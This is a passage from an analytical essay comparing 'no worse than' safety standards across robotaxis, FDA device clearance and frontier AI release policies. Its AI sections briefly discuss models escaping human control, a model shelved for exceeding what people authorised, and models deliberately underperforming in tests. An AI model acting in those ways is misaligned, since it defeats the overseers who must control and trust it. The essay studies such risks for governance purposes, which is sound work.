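The last number is much lower if the cars are much safer than people. If a fleet's true death rate is 80 percent below the human one, the same kind of calculation shows that it would have an 87 percent chance of demonstrating that it is safer after about 580 million miles. With Teoh and colleagues' figures, about 285 million miles would be enough. Their human rate is twice as high, partly because they count every vehicle involved in a fatal crash.

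Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*, and was adding about 50 million a quarter. Clubic reports that this is still too few miles to analyse fatal crashes separately. Waymo instead groups deaths with serious injuries, and by March 2026 it reported 94 percent fewer crashes causing death or serious injury than the human baseline.

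When the expected number of deaths is this small, individual cases matter. Arizona Daily Star's *Data* describes the one death in federal reports on Waymo between June 2025 and May 2026. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car, whose driver fled. The human baseline includes crashes regardless of fault, so a fair comparison has to include this one, even though the Waymo may have done nothing wrong.

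All these calculations treat the fleet as a single unchanging driver. Waymo's miles come from many versions of its software, so a good record shows that the versions were safe on average, but not that the newest version is no worse than the one before it.

### Has the risk moved onto other people?

Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated-vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that a lower average rate of harm can hide risk that has moved onto particular road users. Averages can also hide losses in rare situations, but Koopman's objection is partly about fairness. Pedestrians don't choose to share the road with a robotaxi and gain little from it. He argues that a fleet should not shift risk onto vulnerable people even if it reduces total harm.

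The cyclist row in the IIHS table shows why the objection needs an answer. Waymo's rate was slightly above the human rate, but with only three crashes, the data are compatible with anything from about 60 percent below the human rate to almost four times as high. The overall 68 percent reduction doesn't show how uncertain the result for cyclists is.

The best reply is to count each group separately, over more miles. By March 2026, Waymo reported 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 56 expected from its human baseline, and 6 with pedestrians, compared with 81 expected. The difference would disappear only if the baseline were about six times too high for cyclists and more than 13 times too high for pedestrians. Even the disagreement over San Francisco is smaller than that. This is fairly strong evidence that Waymo has not moved risk onto pedestrians or cyclists as groups, though it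 comes from the company's own analysis.

Drivers behind a robotaxi are another group that might be less safe. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle only about an eighth as often as another vehicle struck them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. Robotaxis might hit others less often, or they might brake abruptly and get hit more. Jang's method uses no mileage, so it can't fully separate these explanations. Teoh and colleagues' rates help, because they show that other vehicles hit Waymo's cars from behind about 40 percent less often than they hit human-driven cars. The interval just includes no difference, but it leaves little room for an increase.

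This reply covers only groups that someone counts, and police records rarely identify wheelchair users, road workers or children near a school bus. Measuring the risk to each group would also take far more miles of driving. Koopman has also criticised company safety dashboards as public relations that play down unusual cases, Infobae reports. Such cases can matter before they cause a crash. In May 2026 Waymo paused its freeway service in several cities to fix how its cars handle construction sites. Federal data listed no such incidents in Phoenix, and a comparison of crash rates would not have prompted the pause.

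A strict ban on shifting risk from one group to another could also increase total deaths. Suppose a fleet would reduce deaths among car occupants from 100 to 40 but raise deaths among pedestrians from 20 to 25. Refusing it would mean 55 more deaths. In practice, a regulator usually has other options, such as approving the fleet only at lower speeds or in some districts while engineers work to reduce the danger to pedestrians. Koopman's objection is a better reason to add a safety condition for each group than to stop comparing fleets with human drivers.

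### How much safer the public wants them to be

Surveys suggest that most people would not accept a self-driving car that was merely no worse than a human driver. In 2019 Peng Liu, Run Yang and Zhigang Xu asked 499 people to accept or reject various levels of traffic risk from self-driving or human-driven cars. Self-driving cars had to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones to be equally tolerable. Half the respondents hoped for a risk about a hundred times lower than today's.

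Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan surveyed 4,566 people for a paper published in 2021 and found similarly extreme demands. They attribute these demands partly to a general distrust of algorithms and partly to people's belief that they drive better than average. That belief can be correct, since a sober, careful driver is safer than an average that includes drunk drivers. Such a driver could be worse off in a car that only matches the average.

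By Teoh and colleagues' figures, Waymo is about three times as safe as human drivers for all crashes and five times as safe for crashes with injuries, close to what Liu's respondents would tolerate. But people who answer a questionnaire about hypothetical risks may behave differently when they can order a cheap ride. Public acceptance also doesn't settle what the standard should be. Jonathan Adkins, who heads the association of US state highway safety offices, complains in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect these cars to be flawless while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause. If a regulator waits for a car five times as safe as people when one twice as safe is available, people will die in crashes that the available car would have avoided.

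### Only one company publishes its miles

Driverless cars can meet a comparative standard, at least for common kinds of harm, but enforcement of such a standard in the United States is weak. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not the miles they drive, though Waymo publishes its miles voluntarily. Cruise had 41 driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, against Waymo's 64, but the researchers could not calculate Cruise's crash rate without its mileage. Cruise stopped driverless operation in October 2023, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path.

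The crash reports also have faults that could mislead a regulator. Companies redacted nearly all the descriptions that Teoh and colleagues read, some of them entirely. Jang found that filtering for cars with no operator selects almost only Waymo crashes, because Cruise recorded its driverless cars as having a remote operator. Towing is also a poor sign of severity, because companies tow driverless cars that can't resume driving themselves, however slight the damage. The reports include 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was.

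NHTSA raised the reporting threshold in 2025, which excludes many trivial incidents. IIHS's president, David Harkey, still considers the reporting system inadequate for continuously monitoring a large expansion. If a company publishes no mileage, a gradual loss of safety could go unnoticed for a long time.

### Medical devices and their ancestors

In US medical device regulation, each product can become the baseline for the next. Since 1976, manufacturers have been able to sell most moderate-risk devices through a procedure known as 510(k) clearance, which doesn't require direct proof that a device is safe. The manufacturer must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, called the predicate. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the new device must not raise different questions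 of safety and effectiveness, and the manufacturer must show that it is at least as safe and effective as the predicate.

The original predicates were devices already on sale when the law took effect, and the FDA had never assessed most of them for safety. In 2011 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, concluded that clearance therefore can't assure that a device is safe. This is a flaw in the criterion, because even a careful comparison with an untested baseline doesn't show that the baseline is acceptable.

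A cleared device can also serve as a predicate, so clearances can form a chain. In 2013 Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the chain behind the ASR XL, an artificial hip in which metal rubs against metal. They found 95 earlier devices spanning more than five decades, including metal hips that surgeons had already abandoned because too many failed. The FDA had cleared the ASR XL without a clinical trial. Its manufacturer, DePuy, recalled it in 2010, when registry data showed that about one patient in eight needed another operation within five years.

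The ASR XL hip implant is more troubling than the bio-creep simulations, in which every new version at least had to pass a test of measured performance. Manufacturers usually argue for substantial equivalence by citing similarities in design and laboratory tests. A change in the shape of a hip socket that looks minor in a design comparison can still make the joint shed metal into the surrounding tissue.

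Studies of recalls support the concern. Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen examined 113 recalls between 2005 and 2009 in the FDA's most serious class, where a device could cause serious harm or death. Of those devices, 71 percent had entered the market through 510(k) clearance and 19 percent through full approval, which usually requires clinical trials. The recalls show that the cheaper 510(k) route has let through such dangerous devices, but not that a cleared device is more likely to fail than an approved one, because the FDA clears thousands of devices a year and fully approves only dozens.

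A 2023 study by Kushal Kadakia and colleagues is more informative about chains. It compared cleared devices that had a recall in the most serious class with similar devices that did not. The recalled devices were about six times as likely to have a predicate with such a recall. Some may have inherited a fault from the predicate, as we would expect from the short argument when the starting point is unsafe, but others may belong to types of device that fail more often.

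Enforcement contributed too. The law bars a device from serving as a predicate if the FDA removed it from the market or a court found that it broke the rules. A manufacturer's voluntary recall doesn't count, so a company can legally claim equivalence to a product that its maker withdrew as dangerous. Closing this gap would keep the comparative criterion but exclude baselines that people no longer accept, as European rail rules already do.

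### Planned changes to learning software

Software that learns makes the chain grow much faster, since a manufacturer might update the software every month. A law that Congress passed in 2022 lets a manufacturer ask the FDA to authorise a set of future changes together with the device. The FDA finalised its guidance on plans for such changes to AI software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

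A plan has three parts. The first describes the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will collect data, retrain the software and test each new version, including the results a version must achieve before release. The third is an assessment of the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The manufacturer can release an update that follows the plan without another application. The software must keep its intended use, and a cleared device must remain substantially equivalent to its predicate.

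The FDA has taken some precautions against drift. The assessment compares each modified version with the unmodified device, a fixed baseline, and must cover the cumulative effect of the changes. By law, another company that uses an updated device as a predicate must compare its own product with the version the FDA authorised, before any changes made under the plan. A series of small losses within one plan therefore can't become the starting point for another company's device.

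The FDA lets the manufacturer choose the statistical test and tolerance and doesn't limit the total chance of error across a series of updates, so repeated testing can let a worse version through. The manufacturer runs the tests and keeps the results in its own files, so the FDA may learn of a bad update only from an inspection or from reports of injured patients.

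## Release rules for frontier models that compare one model with another

US medical regulators compare a new device with one already on the market. Companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, sometimes make a similar comparison when deciding which safeguards a new model needs. Their baseline may be a rival's model that they know little about and that may never have been judged safe.

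### Marginal and absolute risk

A model's absolute risk is the total risk it poses, and its marginal risk is the risk it adds to a baseline. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) list four possible baselines: human performance, the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model and a competitor's model. They concentrate on competitors.

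Whether a model counts as no less safe can depend on the baseline. Suppose a major cyberattack has a 2 percent chance of happening this year if attackers have no AI model, and a 5 percent chance if they have a capable one. The first company to release such a model adds 3 percentage points to the risk. A second company that releases an equally capable model may add almost nothing to the existing risk, but that risk is still 3 points higher than it would be if attackers had no AI model.

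Marginal risk is generally easier to measure than absolute risk, but using a competitor as the baseline is unusual. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a rival had caused more deaths. European rail rules also compare new systems with existing ones, but only with systems that regulators would still approve.

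### Six company frameworks in October 2025

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous capabilities a developer looks for and how it will respond. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of these frameworks referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

| Company | Date of framework | Role of other models |
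|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2025 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It could lower its safeguards if another developer's model had a high or critical capability without comparable ones |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | It might adjust its security if public models with similar capabilities had weaker security |
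| Meta | February 2025 | A model was critical only if a catastrophe would not occur without that particular model |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | It considered how much a model added to available tools, including open-weight models |
| Amazon | February 2025 | It looked for a material gain over public research and existing tools, which might include other models |

Only Anthropic and OpenAI gave reasons. Anthropic argued that if another developer was already creating the danger, the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards would be small. Anthropic would also acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI argued that a rival's unsafe model would limit how much its own safeguards could achieve. To change them, it had to confirm the facts rigorously, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change, and stay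 more protective than the other developer.

These arguments are somewhat persuasive. If anyone can download a model that gives instructions for an attack, blocking the same instructions in other models may protect few people. Safeguards also take time and money, and Williams and colleagues suspect that companies worry about falling behind competitors, though this reason appears in none of the frameworks.

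Under Meta's definition, neither of two equally dangerous models is critical if two companies release them in the same week and either would be enough for an attack. Withholding only one model would not prevent the attack, although withholding both would. Williams and colleagues describe a similar problem in law. A worker develops cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure at any two would have caused it. Each mine's operator can argue that its conduct made no difference, but some courts would hold all five liable.

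### What a company would have to establish

To use a competitor's model as a reason for weaker safeguards, a company would have to establish three things:

1. The competitor's model has the dangerous capability.
2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker.
3. Lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

Companies find even their own models hard to assess. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025, it applied stronger protections before it had determined whether the model needed them. A company assessing a rival's model may have to rely solely on published claims, which can be exaggerated or based on different tests. If it overestimates the rival's capability, it could wrongly conclude that it has reason to relax its own protections. Companies have occasionally evaluated each other's models, which helps but requires the rival's cooperation.

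Safeguards are even harder to observe from outside. A developer may keep some of them secret, and filtering the training data may leave no obvious trace in the model's answers. Two companies can also get the same protection from different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous methods for measuring how well their safeguards work.

The last judgement needs a limit on how much total risk may rise. OpenAI's framework used the word "meaningfully" and Anthropic's used "small", but neither explained how the company would make the assessment. A company under commercial pressure also has an incentive to find that its rival is dangerous and careless, so its errors may lean toward that finding.

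### Why total risk can still rise

Even if the company judges its rival correctly, total harm can rise because more people use the less protected models. Suppose a small company's chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in 10 of every million conversations, and a large company's does so in 1 of every million. The small company's chatbot has a million conversations a month and the large company's has 50 million, so together they give dangerous advice in 60 conversations a month. If the large company lowers its safeguards to the small company's level, its model is still no worse than its competitor's, but the total rises to 510.

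For deliberate misuse, extra users matter less, because one determined attacker can look for the least protected model. But the attacker must know which model that is and be able to switch to it. A less capable but famous chatbot with new gaps in its safeguards may reach people who would never have found or managed to run the other model. An attacker can also combine models, for example using one to plan a break-in and another to write the code. Williams and colleagues think a second unprotected model would probably add some risk.

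The argument for comparative release rules is weakest for loss of control. If one model has a 1 percent chance of escaping human control, adding a second with the same independent chance raises the chance that at least one escapes to nearly 2 percent. Each can cause its own disaster, so the first model's risk is no reason to ignore the second's. Escaped models might also exchange code or amplify each other's harmful behaviour.

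Small increases in risk can also accumulate, because each company compares itself with a market that its competitors have already made riskier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls this "risk creep". Standards could also fall suddenly if one careless company gave all the others a reason to relax theirs. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the other developer would keep it from setting a new lowest standard, but the rest of the industry could still fall towards the existing one.

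### Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic rewrote its framework in February 2026 and had amended it four times by July. The old policy promised to keep the risk from Anthropic's own models acceptable whatever other developers did, although a clause about competitors qualified that promise. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that the risk to society depends on what every developer does. It argues that if a careful company pauses alone, the least careful ones set the pace of development, and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research.

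The new policy therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic does not promise to follow alone. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, explain that Anthropic used to start from a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did not match them. It now starts from a lower level and goes higher if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead. For example, Anthropic used to commit to security strong enough to stop a state from stealing its more advanced models, but now only recommends this for the industry.

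Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguards, and it promises to keep its protections against chemical and biological weapons at least as strong as they are now. This is a no-degradation criterion for safeguards, which is weaker than one for risk, because the risk can still rise if a new model contains more information about making weapons and the safeguards stay the same.

The policy also has new rules for arguments about marginal risk. They apply if Anthropic finds that AI systems across the industry pose a high absolute risk, and justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that other developers' systems pose risks anyway. Anthropic must then explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', how the comparison affected its decision, what benefits it expects, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board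 and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the total.

Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons uses a fixed baseline. Anthropic asks whether a model could replace scarce experts whom a well-funded team would otherwise need, for example in a world with only the best AI models of 2023. With that baseline, a competitor's release in 2026 does not make Anthropic's next model look safer.

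Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. They later came to see it more positively, because they thought that Anthropic would probably not have paused in practice and that keeping the old escape clause would have rewarded it for claiming that any extra risk was small. They still worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports, and that Anthropic mostly assesses its own work. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit, but this does not commit it to pausing.

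Anthropic still applies an absolute rule in one situation. If it has a model that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it must make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay development and release as needed until it can make that argument or no longer has a significant lead.

### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

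The European Union's rules include a more demanding comparison. AI companies can use the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Commission says the code's safety chapter concerns only the few providers of the most advanced models. Markus Anderljung, who co-wrote the GovAI brief, was a vice-chair of a group that drafted the code.

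A company that signs the code must identify each model's systemic risks. These include help with weapons of mass destruction, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The company may release a model only if it judges the risks acceptable, with a safety margin. The code relaxes some duties if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model".

The reference model must meet three conditions:

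- It has been through a full risk assessment that found its risks acceptable, and the EU's AI Office has received the report. A model already on the market when the code appeared can qualify without this.
- The company relying on it knows enough about its design, capabilities, behaviour and safeguards.
- There are no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The code assumes that a company knows enough for a comparison about its own models, and about another developer's model if it has everything needed for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. A rival's closed model would rarely qualify, so the code avoids much of the guesswork in the company frameworks.

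To count as similarly safe or safer, the new model must meet three further conditions:

- The company can foresee no materially different way for the harm to come about.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on relevant up-to-date benchmarks. The code disregards negligible differences and minor gains in capability that do not materially increase the risk.
- No known difference between the models could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk, and there are no other reasonable grounds to expect one.

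The company must also leave a margin for measurement error and missing information. It makes the comparison separately for each systemic risk, so better protection against cyberattacks cannot offset worse protection against biological weapons. A new flagship model that is better than its predecessor at dangerous tasks would usually fail the comparison, so the rule is mainly useful for smaller or cheaper versions of a model.

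If the new model passes, the company need not have independent outside evaluators test it for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards. The company can also skip publishing a summary of its model report. If the model passes for every identified risk, the company can also skip the updates it would otherwise have to send the AI Office every six months for its most capable models. The company must still assess the new model, judge its risks acceptable and justify the comparison in its report to the AI Office.

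The comparison therefore reduces the evidence required, but the absolute requirement still applies. If the reference model loses its status, the company has six months to find another or take on the full set of duties. The most obvious gap in the short argument for no degradation is that it needs an acceptable starting point, and this rule addresses that gap better than one that accepts any competitor's model as the baseline.

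It doesn't close the gap completely. Models already on the market when the code appeared can serve as references without a full assessment, much as American device makers could cite products sold before the 1976 law. The code also doesn't expressly stop a model judged similarly safe from becoming the reference for another. One could argue that such a model doesn't qualify, because the code relaxes parts of its assessment and a reference needs to have completed the full process. If regulators allowed chains of references, the small differences that the code disregards could add up, though every model in the chain would still need an acceptable level of risk.

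The benchmark condition is better at detecting new abilities than new inclinations. A model fine-tuned on insecure software may be no more capable than the original but more willing to do harm. The code counts differences in a model's behaviour, but only those that the company knows about and could reasonably expect to matter. It also lets the company do without outside evaluators, who are among the people most likely to find the other differences.

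The European Commission's code uses a looser comparison for model theft. A company need not follow the code's security rules for a model that is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download, even if nobody has judged the downloadable model safe. The reasoning is plausible because a thief would gain little that was not already free, but it does not show whether the free model should be available.

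### Two decisions in 2026

Two decisions in 2026 show how the standards differ in practice. Developers publish a document called a system card with a new model. In the July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic rated the model's alignment risk, the danger from its own misbehaviour, as "very low". In the September card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic rated this risk higher, as "low", but released the model anyway.

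By these ratings, Opus 5.5 fails a strict no-degradation test against its predecessor. Anthropic's policy instead calls for an analysis of the absolute risk that remains after safeguards and an explanation of why the benefits justify it. A rating of "low" can satisfy this even if the last model's was "very low". The decision therefore fits an absolute standard, but that standard is not a fixed limit, because the policy can allow more risk when the benefits grow.

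The ratings are also too coarse to show how much a model's risk has changed. A slight increase in risk could move a model into the next rating, while a noticeable increase could leave its rating unchanged. A developer may choose a higher rating because it is less certain about the risk, without evidence that the model behaves worse. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automated AI research, but acknowledged that such decisions were "more subjective than we would like".

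OpenAI made the opposite decision about GPT-6.1 Astra. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the model's planned October release. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what people had authorised.

That reason concerns the model's own behaviour, regardless of how its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, behaved. A model that exceeded its authority as often as its predecessor would pass a no-degradation test but could still fail a requirement to stay in scope. So an absolute standard is the more natural reading here too. The evidence is weaker than for Anthropic, because it is a news report of OpenAI's reason rather than a written release rule, and OpenAI may also have compared the two models.

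On the public evidence, Anthropic accepted a worse rating because it still considered the risk low enough, and OpenAI held back a model because it considered the model's behaviour unacceptable. Neither decision supports the idea that companies release a model whenever it is no worse than the last one.

### Arguing that a system is safe enough in itself

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace the formal use of safety cases to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical equipment have since adopted them, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included them in their frameworks.

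Unlike a marginal-risk clause, a safety case has to justify the system's own level of risk. Showing that a competitor's model is just as dangerous would not establish that a model is safe. A comparison can still be part of the evidence. If an earlier model has a sound safety case, a developer can argue that the new one differs only in ways that leave the risk unchanged. The EU's reference models work roughly this way.

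Suppose a developer wants to argue that its model cannot help criminals carry out a new kind of cyberattack, and the model has failed all 50 hacking tasks in a test. At 95 percent confidence, that result alone is compatible with a success rate of up to about 6 percent on similar tasks. The developer also has to explain why the tasks are at least as easy as a real attack, why criminals could not get more out of the model than the testers did, and why the model was not deliberately underperforming. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published template for linking such a claim directly to evidence without an argument of this kind.

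Their main objection is that AI developers tend to write the safety case after they have built the model. In other industries, engineers begin the case with the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They identify hazards early, change the design to reduce them, and record why the changes should work. Feakins and colleagues write that aircraft are not safe to fly merely because they didn't crash in tests. A case that starts with a finished language model and lists the harmful things it did not do leaves out most of this work.

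A safety case can also turn into "paper safety", a document that people write to confirm a decision they have already made. Feakins and colleagues see a similar worry in the work of the alignment researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks developers should focus on collecting evidence instead of arguing for a conclusion. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. They also acknowledge that the tests in existing AI safety cases are rigorous and want to keep them as part of a longer process.

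In September 2026 OpenAI proposed safety cases for training runs. This partly answers the objection about timing, because a developer that has to make its case before a run can still change the data, the reward or the limits on what the model can reach. Making the case earlier doesn't make it easier, because nobody can yet calculate how a new reward will change a language model's behaviour in every setting, in the way an aircraft engineer can calculate how a thicker fan blade will withstand a bird strike. The case therefore has to cover what happens if the model turns out worse than expected, including how the developer would notice and whether it could stop the run in time.
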